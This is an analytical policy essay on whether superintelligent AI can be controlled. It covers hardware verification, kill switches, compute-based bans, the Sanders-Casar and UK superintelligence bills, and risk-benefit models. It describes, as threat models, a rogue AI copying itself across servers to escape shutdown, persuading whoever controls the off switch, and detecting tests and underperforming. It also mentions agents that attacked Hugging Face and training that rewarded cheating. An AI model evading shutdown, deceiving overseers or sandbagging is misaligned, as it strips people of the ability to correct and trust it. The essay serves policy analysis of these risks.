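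Getting better at finding proofs also doesn't make the proofs describe the physical world more accurately. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers verified the landing software but had no proof that the craft would land safely. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk in a Mars mission, so flawless software would leave the other 80 per cent.

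To rely on a proof about hardware, people must also know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. The machine could have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. Dickson thinks that only intensive and continuous physical inspection could settle this, and that AI companies would be unlikely to agree to it.

In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro replied that the aim was to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, and that secure hardware could firmly limit how much compute an AI system gets and whether it can replicate. Another participant objected that a hostile system could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge" and thought the most dangerous period would come before all AI systems ran on proven hardware.

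The narrower aim is much more realistic. Engineers can specify and test whether a chip stops when its licence expires, whereas the claim that a program harms nobody is about the whole world. But a chip that reliably stops gives people a better way to halt a superintelligence, not a way to steer one. Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI because only a proof can guarantee safety. That argument shows superintelligence to be uncontrollable only in the sense that its safety can't be guaranteed, and only for systems without proofs.

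### Can people just pull the plug?

Clegg's answer to Bostrom was to cut the power, at the power station if necessary. Even a superintelligent program can't run on a machine that is off. Every copy needs chips, electricity and cooling, and people own and maintain nearly all the equipment that provides them. A system that wrecked the economy would also wreck its own supply of spare parts, unless it already had robots that could run the mines and factories.

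But people need to know which machines to switch off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats locating hardware as a basic condition, because authorities can't inspect or shut down machines they can't find. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says there is "no single plug to pull", because the strongest systems run across many computers. Vox adds that models such as Claude already run in several data centres, and that a rogue system could copy itself to other servers before anyone reacted. A thousand copies in one building draw about 10 megawatts, but if they are scattered across a thousand office buildings, each draws only 10 kilowatts, which the electricity company is unlikely to notice.

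Once copies have spread that widely, the remaining options are drastic. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three for the research institute RAND: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. None was reliable, and each could itself do enormous damage, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). Before choosing among them, a government would also have to work out what was attacking it. This was a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

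Even a system in a known location can be hard to switch off if hospitals and the electricity grid depend on it. The AI Kill Switch Act accounts for this by requiring the department to consider both backups and the risk to critical infrastructure. A backup is useful only if somebody maintains it, which costs money even in years when nobody needs it.

The person who controls the off switch is another weakness. A superintelligence might persuade them that the alarm is false, or that a shutdown would do more harm than good, which could be true. Chip licences that expire would help, because the machines would stop unless people acted. The system would then have to persuade several people to renew the licences, instead of one person to do nothing.

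Cutting the power is therefore a strong measure against a system that has not spread and that people can locate and do without. Governments and companies can work to maintain those conditions, but they can't easily restore them once a system has copied itself onto thousands of unknown computers.

### What hardware control offers a ban

Hardware control is more useful for enforcing a ban on large training runs than for enforcing a rule that permits only controllable systems. Inspectors may be able to find out whether somebody used more than a set number of operations to train a system, but they can't tell from its weights whether people could control it.

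Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of such a ban into three tasks. Inspectors have to make sure known chips are used within the rules, track new chips, and find hidden ones.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would gather known chips into monitored sites. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the work operators declare. If 1 per cent of the declared records are false and inspectors rerun 300 at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If inspectors still can't tell what some chips are doing, they can switch those chips off. New chips are also manageable because few factories make them. Authorities could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, or stop production.

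Hidden chips are the hardest part of controlling the hardware. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite this count, think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for. Anyone who could assemble, power and hide a tenth of those would have enough for a site of 100,000 chips.

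A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a unit of measurement) draws about 10 megawatts. It fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building that size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. If the owner is hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even 10,000 to 100,000 chips would escape detection. They consider only what is technically possible, so their estimates don't cover a government that refuses to let inspectors in.

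Proposals differ on where the limit should be. Aguirre's would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ operations, while the draft treaty sets the limit a thousand times lower, at 10²⁴. The treaty also has a separate limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing model, and would monitor groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s.

Even those strict rules would leave large gaps. Sixteen 80-gigabyte H100s can hold the trillion-weight model, so somebody with a copy from before the ban could run it without reaching the monitoring threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis, although they expect better training methods to make those chips more useful for evading a ban. A ban enforced through hardware could stop the giant training runs that leading developers now depend on. It would do much less to control existing models, which people could use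 to look for training methods that need less computing power and would make the ban harder to enforce.

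## Can a law say which systems are beyond control?

A limit on compute restricts every large training run, including any that would produce a controllable system. Two bills from September 2026 are instead meant to single out the dangerous systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsored the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders's office announced it in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which quotes Sanders as wanting to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control" and Casar as wanting to ban those "too powerful to control".

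A court could not apply either phrase as it stands. Nobody fully controls any large neural network, so a literal ban on systems people can't fully control would cover every chatbot on sale. The American bill therefore defines superintelligence mainly by how well a system performs compared with people, and the British bill defines it by the damage a system could do to the state.

### The American definition

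Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they released with the announcement, gave two tests, and a system that met either would count as a superintelligence. They introduced the full bill on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes its tests in slightly different terms:

| | Early summary | Bill as introduced |
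|---|---|---|
| Performance test | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily do so after modification | Exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks |
| Disempowerment test | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

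The change from "match or exceed" to "exceed" brings the bill closer to the usual meaning of "superintelligence". Most writers use "AGI" for a system that only matches people across many tasks. But the new wording still sets a lower bar than Bostrom's definition, which compares a system with the best human brains.

The performance test also leaves open which humans the system has to beat. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and beats the average adult on 90 of them, a trained professional on 55 and the best living expert on 20. It exceeds average adults and professionals at most tasks, so it is illegal if either group is the standard, but it is legal if the standard is the best experts. The choice of tasks matters too. A machine that is good at proving theorems would score highly on a list with forty branches of mathematics and one kind of office work.

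The performance test doesn't measure control. A law based on it would ban a system that outperforms everyone even if it stops whenever its owner tells it to, but would not cover a clumsy program that copied itself across the internet and that nobody could delete. The sponsors want to ban systems that people can't control, so they are assuming that those systems are the ones that outperform people at most things.

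The disempowerment test matches the worry more closely, but it is much harder to apply in advance. A developer cannot safely let a system try to disempower humanity to find out whether it can.

### The British definition

The campaigning organisation ControlAI wrote the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police as they do their work. The definition Sobel introduced, as quoted in the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers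 seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, differs only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities".

Sobel told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. The bill defines superintelligent AI as a system that can get the better of the army, the police, the intelligence services and the government, so the claim is largely true by definition. The open question is whether developers are likely to build such a system.

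The definition does not make the claim wholly true by definition, for two reasons. A system that could defeat the police might still obey its developer. And to "circumvent" an authority is much easier than to neutralise it, since ordinary criminals circumvent the police every day. The requirement of serious damage to national security excludes minor cases.

The word "can" also leaves unclear whether a system's surroundings count. A system that is brilliant at strategy but runs on a sealed computer with no connections might be unable to harm anyone until somebody lets it out. If the seal counts, a well-contained system is not legally a superintelligence, and its developer could argue that the ban doesn't apply. Otherwise, the system is illegal however secure its containment is.

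The definition depends on what a system can do, so it covers an obedient system as well as a hostile one. In his speech, Sobel described superintelligence as a rogue power "under no one's command", but the bill doesn't require a system to be rogue. The bill also binds the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence could not lawfully build a system able to overpower an army, even if it would do so only on a general's orders.

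There are good reasons to write the law this way. Inspectors can test some of a system's abilities, but nobody can yet read its aims from its weights. A thief could also retrain an obedient system to obey someone else. However, the bill then bans powerful systems whether or not anyone can control them, and Sobel's argument that nobody could control such a system supports only part of that ban.

Sobel also backs a separate proposal, in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, whose definition instead covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be able to do all three, and because one of them is escaping human oversight, the definition explicitly includes loss of control.

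### Why good safeguards would not be a defence

Under the British draft, intentionally working to develop a superintelligence is an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company could have to pay £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally order the model's weights destroyed. It would be no defence that the work was meant to bring benefits, or that the developer followed a voluntary code of practice "purporting to prevent, limit or mitigate risk".

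People can also commit the offence recklessly. In deciding whether they did, the court must consider the precautions they took, except to the extent that these were meant to manage the risks from a superintelligence rather than to prevent anyone from developing one. Filtering hacking manuals out of the training data would count in the developer's favour, but a reliable off switch would not. The off switch might still shorten a prison term, because at sentencing the court must consider any steps the offender took to limit the risk.

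The draft would thus write into law the claim that superintelligence is uncontrollable. Evidence that a developer could control the system would be no defence, just as someone who built a private nuclear bomb could not plead that it was behind a good lock. This makes the law simple to enforce, because no jury has to decide between experts who disagree about containment. But the claim reflects present knowledge. If researchers found a dependable method of control, a developer who used it would still be guilty until Parliament changed the law. The draft requires ministers to keep reviewing its rules on precautions, but not the ban itself.

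### Hacking, deception and other warning signs

By the time a system could overpower an army, an order to delete it might come too late. Both bills therefore also cover signs that developers are getting close to building one.

The British draft names four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use that skill "independently". It still counts as independent under the draft if people only supply it with resources or carry out its instructions.

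The American bill covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article. They include hacking and the ability to automate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system's ability to modify its own functions.

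| Warning sign | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Bans any system that can do it | Bans work designed to make a system materially better at it |
| Help with weapons | Bans any system that can give it | Bans work designed to improve a system's ability to develop them independently |
| Deception | Bans any system that can deceive humans | Bans work designed to improve manipulation that leads to serious harm |
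| Automated AI research | Bans any system that can automate or greatly accelerate it | Bans pursuing it where AI systems act with "material autonomy" |
| Compute | Pauses work on systems whose training took 10²⁵ operations or more | Monitors who uses it |

The American bill would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the six characteristics. The British draft mostly restricts improving systems, so a company could keep running a model that is already good at hacking, though ministers could order it to stop for up to six months at a time.

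Reason points out that Sanders and Casar said in September that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, their bill would outlaw models that people already use. The ban on deception alone might be enough to outlaw them. Researchers have had language models play the party game Mafia, and a model that can bluff in that game can deceive humans. Yet Roll Call reported that Casar told reporters the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

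A rule that covers any system showing at least one of six signs will also produce many false alarms. Suppose each sign has its own test, each test wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless systems, and the errors are independent. The chance that a harmless system fails at least one test is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. The rule is also good at finding dangerous systems. If each test caught only half of them, the six together would catch 98 per cent. Whether the false alarms are worth accepting depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous system.

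In Britain, the difficulty would be that skills overlap. A model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at breaking it. The draft would require the Home Secretary to make rules about abilities, which could include ordinary programming, that are harmless in themselves but produce "transferable gains" in a listed skill. If a developer's work materially improved a model's hacking ability, a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence but would still have to decide whether the developer acted unreasonably. The Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament why the rules go no further than necessary, and review that explanation at least every six months.

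Inspectors could test a system without the company watching, so the company could not easily prepare the model for the next test. This would help little if the model detected the test and performed below its ability.

Of the warning signs, automated AI research is the closest to the idea of a system that people can no longer steer. Casar now favours a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Reason notes that the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The article also cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models have recently improved at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI contributed to the research. Lawyers could argue about whether doubling the rate "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers systems that "automate" research, and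 it does not qualify that word.

The British draft is more careful, banning automated research only where the AI system decides or materially influences the aims or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. Companies could therefore use AI heavily in research as long as someone signed off each important stage, but signing off could become the empty routine that Aguirre predicted. The draft's definition of the four skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its clause on research has no such wording. Unless a court applied the same exclusion there, a company might stay within the law by having someone approve everything without understanding it.

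### Three systems under both bills

A legal definition could be tested on a leading AI model on sale today, an adviser that outperforms every human expert but always obeys the ministers it serves, and a tool that can only break into computer networks, including military ones.

| | Leading model | Obedient adviser | Hacking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| American performance test | Depends on which people it has to beat | Meets it | Doesn't meet it |
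| American disempowerment test | Probably doesn't meet it | Unclear, since it might plan but be unable to act | Meets it only if cyberattacks alone could disempower humanity |
| American warning signs | Has at least one, by the sponsors' own account | Almost certainly has several | Has one |
| British definition | Probably doesn't meet it | Meets it if its abilities could defeat the authorities | Meets it if it could cripple the police or the army |
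| British warning signs | Legal to keep using, but not to make a better hacker | Building it would almost certainly mean improving a listed skill | Illegal to develop, if it works without an expert directing it |

Unlike the ordinary definition of superintelligence, the British one never mentions general intelligence, so the hacking tool could qualify even though it can't write a letter or play chess. The draft covers only systems that adapt in ways their developers have not fully specified, so it would exclude a program that followed a fixed script. The American performance test has the opposite fault. It excludes the hacking tool, which only the list of warning signs could then cover.

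The obedient adviser is the hardest case for the argument from uncontrollability. The American bill would ban it simply because it is better than people. Under the British bill, a jury would have to decide what a system that only gives advice "can" do. If it could devise a plan for a coup that its users could carry out, a prosecutor could argue that the system can defeat the authorities, and a defence lawyer could reply that the users would be defeating them.

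The leading model is also not always clearly different from the hacking tool. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, an article for ControlAI, Bilge (2026) reports that OpenAI can no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest rating in its own framework, in one of its models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face evaded two companies, which is well short of defeating an army. But a model rated "critical" might meet the British definition long before it was better than people at most things.

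### Can perplexity measure how far AI exceeds people?

Some developers want a numerical limit. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. They suggested perplexity as the measure. The idea of using it came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

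Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a passage of text, using the probability it assigned to each word before seeing it. If it gave the N words that actually came the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a language model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16, and the perplexity is one over the square root of that, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is attractive to a regulator because anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate it quickly, without judging whether an answer was good.

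Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results.

These are strong objections. Post-training can make a model much better at completing long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company at its perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way. The limit might even encourage the kind of training that reinforced cheating before July's attack.

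A company could easily game the perplexity figure. It could add a program that moves half of every word's probability to a meaningless symbol, and ignores that symbol whenever the model writes. Halving each word's probability doubles the perplexity, so the model looks far weaker even though its answers are the same. An inspector with full access would find this trick, but would probably miss some subtler ones.

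A perplexity limit also couldn't simply be a multiple of a human score, because people are poor at predicting the next word. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time did it better. Someone would have to set the limit by testing what models with a given perplexity can do, but perplexity was supposed to replace such tests.

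### Requiring control instead of defining its absence

A law can also leave superintelligence undefined and require developers to show that they control whatever they build. Altman and Brockman's demand for safeguards at each limit works partly like this, and so does the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires certain companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems.

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks. It requires them to assess how likely people are to lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The other three risks, which concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks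 and harmful manipulation, closely match three of the British precursor skills.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is the same as the one for the American pause, but the EU applies it more flexibly. A company can argue that its model is harmless despite being above the threshold, and the European Commission can apply the rules to a dangerous model below it. This flexibility is useful because a later, more efficient model might be more dangerous with less training.

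The EU's approach avoids deciding in advance which systems nobody could control. Its weakness is that each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's supervision. A company less willing than OpenAI to withhold a model might choose a lax standard.

British ministers have been reluctant to base law on the concept of superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, told the House of Lords that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, though the government had to take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When Sobel presented the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it but was considering narrower measures on national security.

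Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since proposed a principle rather than a definition. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

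Burnham's principle covers weak systems as well as strong ones, and it puts the burden on those who want to build them. But governments could all sign it and interpret it differently. One might require only an off switch, another that people understand what a system is doing, and a third that its own officials, rather than a foreign company, are the humans in control. Disclosure and independent checks are easier to put into a treaty, because others can see whether a country has done them.

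### How precise does a threshold have to be?

Laws on other hazards also use thresholds that measure danger poorly. In 1967 Britain made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. Some experienced drinkers drive steadily with 90 milligrams but can still be punished, while some new drivers are dangerous with 60 but within the limit. The Road Traffic Act 1988 partly makes up for this with a separate offence of driving while unfit through drink, which has no numerical limit.

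A law on AI could copy that arrangement, with a measurable limit, such as one on compute, and a broader offence for dangerous systems that fall below it. An imperfect threshold is therefore not a sufficient objection to either bill. The bigger difficulty for both is where to set the threshold. In a 1964 study, Robert Borkenstein and colleagues compared thousands of drivers who had crashed in Grand Rapids, Michigan, with thousands who had passed the same places safely. They found that crashes became much more likely as blood alcohol rose. No such data can exist for superintelligence, because nobody has built it. Incidents with weaker systems show how often those systems break rules, but not what level of hacking skill or compute would put a system permanently beyond control.

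Legislators can also correct a drink-driving limit. Scotland lowered its limit to 50 milligrams in 2014, and researchers could compare accident figures from before and after. If a legislature set the limit for superintelligence too high, the accident that exposed the mistake might leave nobody able to correct it. If it set the limit too low, the country would give up useful systems and might never learn whether they were dangerous.

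## How far does the claim support not building superintelligence at all?

Someone can accept that people could not control a superintelligence and still oppose a ban on building one. The system might do no harm, its benefits might be worth the danger, or a ban might leave the work to more reckless developers. A complete argument for a ban has to deal with all three possibilities:

1. If anyone builds a superintelligence, people will probably not control it.
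2. A superintelligence that nobody controls would probably cause a catastrophe.
3. The benefits of building one do not outweigh that risk, or people can get them in another way.
4. A ban would work better than the alternatives, even if some developers broke it.
5. Governments should therefore ban superintelligence.

The claim that superintelligence is uncontrollable supplies only the first premise.

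The second premise needs its own support, because a system that takes orders from nobody could still treat people well. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a system able to disempower people would plausibly cause their extinction. Such a system might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals unrelated to human survival. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that the treaty cites, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

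Estimates like these combine the first two premises. Someone who thinks control has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and that 40 per cent of failures would be catastrophic, should put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent.

### What each version of the claim supports

Even if the other premises are all true, the policy depends on which version of uncontrollability stands in the first one:

| Version | What it supports | Why |
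|---|---|---|
| No-design | A permanent ban | Waiting could never produce a design that people could control. |
| Present-methods | A ban until methods change | A new method could make the first premise false. |
| No-guarantee | Nothing yet | People accept many risks without a guarantee, so someone first has to say what risk is acceptable. |

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The scientists calculated that the danger was extremely small and went ahead. Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, retells the story in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* to argue that AI researchers have done no such reassuring calculation and are warning that the danger is large. His example also shows that AI researchers lack a credible estimate that the risk is low, which is a much weaker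 requirement than a guarantee of safety.

The difference matters for licensing. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to make AI companies "guarantee that systems are controllable and safe" before developing them and again before releasing them. If the no-guarantee version is true and a regulator reads that demand literally, no company could get a licence for a superintelligence or even a chatbot, so a workable licence would have to state a maximum risk instead.

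The most widely supported call for a ban fits the present-methods version of the claim. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there was a broad consensus among scientists that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and strong support from the public. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* names signatories with little in common politically, such as Bannon and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser.

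The first condition requires scientists to agree both that a safe method exists and that developers would use it, because its wording is "will be done". But it doesn't require a proof, and it doesn't specify how much agreement counts as a consensus.

The second condition has little to do with control. The public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, perhaps because of its effect on jobs. Survey results that a reader posted under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) suggest the condition is far from met. Only 5 per cent of respondents supported fast, unregulated development, and 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe.

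The draft treaty has a longer list of possible conditions. Alignment researchers would need years of success solving problems of this kind, and experts would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. The list also includes strong controls on misuse and a single cautious project under global monitoring. In *New report*, an online discussion of the treaty, one participant objects that the treaty has no exit plan, and another replies that it sets up an international body with the power to change the rules.

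Other supporters use a temporary premise to justify an open-ended ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that there is "no technical solution in sight" and calls for an international prohibition, without saying what would end it. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, adds that one brilliant scientist's solution would not be enough, because another company or country could still rush ahead without it. This is a good reason to keep strict rules after a breakthrough, but those rules could require everyone to use the solution instead of banning superintelligence.

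In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also base their argument on current techniques. Bostrom observes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

In an interview that Reason cites, Representative Casar described the narrower bill he now favours, against AI that improves itself, as necessary "until we have better control on the situation". The two main measures in the broader bill he introduced with Sanders are a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and only the pause has an end point. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office, the pause would last until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would keep enforcing the ban after that.

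### Is it too early for a ban?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, rejects the first premise. In remarks quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun compares the debate to one about jet engine safety in 1920. The first jet aircraft did not fly until 1939, and engineers made jets safe by building them, testing them and correcting the faults. A ban in 1920 would have stopped that work. LeCun expects AI to become safe in the same way, with mistakes that may hurt some people, as they did in aviation, but will not wipe out humanity. LeCun says it is "extremely premature" to call the problem unsolvable when nobody has even a half-credible design.

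In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun thinks the pessimists imagine developers releasing superintelligence without testing it first. He compares this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and sending it across the ocean untested with a thousand people aboard, which nobody would have done.

Supporters of a ban have a good reply to part of this. Engineers can study the wreckage of a test aircraft and build a better one, but if a superintelligence escapes and kills everyone, nobody is left to correct the design. LeCun's comparison therefore assumes that people will survive early failures, which the two sides dispute. Tests on weaker systems help only if the results carry over to stronger ones.

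The comparison with 1920 has also become less apt, because companies are now openly trying to build superintelligence and OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The draft treaty's argument against delaying a pause is that no method reliably predicts when a system will acquire dangerous abilities. A government that waits for clear evidence may get it only after someone has trained the dangerous system. It would then have to control everyone who could run that system as well as everyone who could train another.

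LeCun is right that people learn to make things safe largely by building them. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models and train small ones, but it would prohibit the larger models that might best show whether a safety method still works as systems become more capable. This would make the treaty's own condition, a long record of success, hard to meet.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the concept of superintelligence because they doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could rise far above people. They think power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that people can decide how much of it to give a system. They recommend familiar controls, such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions, and want society to become better at withstanding attacks and accidents. AI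 Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their views that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible" and that control without alignment is enough.

A ban doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. The test in the British bill, for example, is only whether a system could overcome the police, the army and the government. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no such system is possible, a ban limited to such systems would do very little harm. Their criticism is stronger against a ban with a wide definition, which would stop useful work to prevent something they think could never happen.

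The draft treaty also argues that stronger defences probably would not be enough. For some technologies, such as biological weapons, attack may take far fewer resources than defence. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers could have the advantage at first, for instance before anyone had repaired the software that runs a country's infrastructure.

### How much risk would the benefits justify?

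Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF, argues in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower the cost of living. He says these benefits are already tangible, while "many of the most dire risks remain speculative". ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) called present systems "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that present systems can also be autonomous threats.

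Aguirre replies that people can build controllable AI tools that drive discovery and cure diseases. If so, a ban limited to superintelligence would give up only the benefits that these tools could not provide. Nobody knows how large those benefits are. A narrow tool might find a treatment for one cancer, but slowing ageing could require much broader scientific ability.

Suppose that success would bring a gain G and catastrophe a loss L, and that not building has a value of zero. If the chance of catastrophe is p, building is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. It is a losing bet whenever

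p > G / (G + L).

If catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, the limit on acceptable risk is 1 per cent. At a risk of 2 per cent, with success valued at 1, the expected value of building is 0.98 − 1.98 = −1. Somebody who values the outcomes this way can oppose building even if they think control will very probably work, so they don't need a proof that control is impossible.

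Bostrom reaches a very different limit by valuing the outcomes differently. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the comparison is with a patient who will die without a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building then raises average life expectancy if

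(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. This is the same rule as before, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. If superintelligence extended life to only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Most people would probably refuse a 97 per cent chance of immediate death, whatever the other 3 per cent offered. Bostrom does not recommend accepting it. The later models in the paper give extra years of life less value as a life gets longer, and allow people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In the basic model with waiting, the best delay in years is

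t = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is about seven years, by which time the risk is 10 per cent. If it starts at 5 per cent, the formula recommends no delay at all.

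These results depend heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, and leaves future generations for later work. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of superintelligence against other dangers to humanity as a whole, so ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting. If other causes have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity, and the risk from superintelligence has the same starting value of 50 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is about 21 years. By then the risk from superintelligence is below half a per cent. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble.

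Critics object to what Bostrom's calculation leaves out. One participant in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, expects people to cite the paper in favour of acceleration even though the calculation ignores most of the moral and practical problems. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It does establish that refusing to build has a downside, which the first calculation set at zero.

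### What if somebody breaks the ban?

Castro also argues that China would keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stopped, so an American ban would give China an advantage without removing the danger. The draft treaty partly supports this. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

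A national ban by itself is therefore weak protection. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence first and then build a coalition. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers have asked the prime minister to support Sobel's bill.

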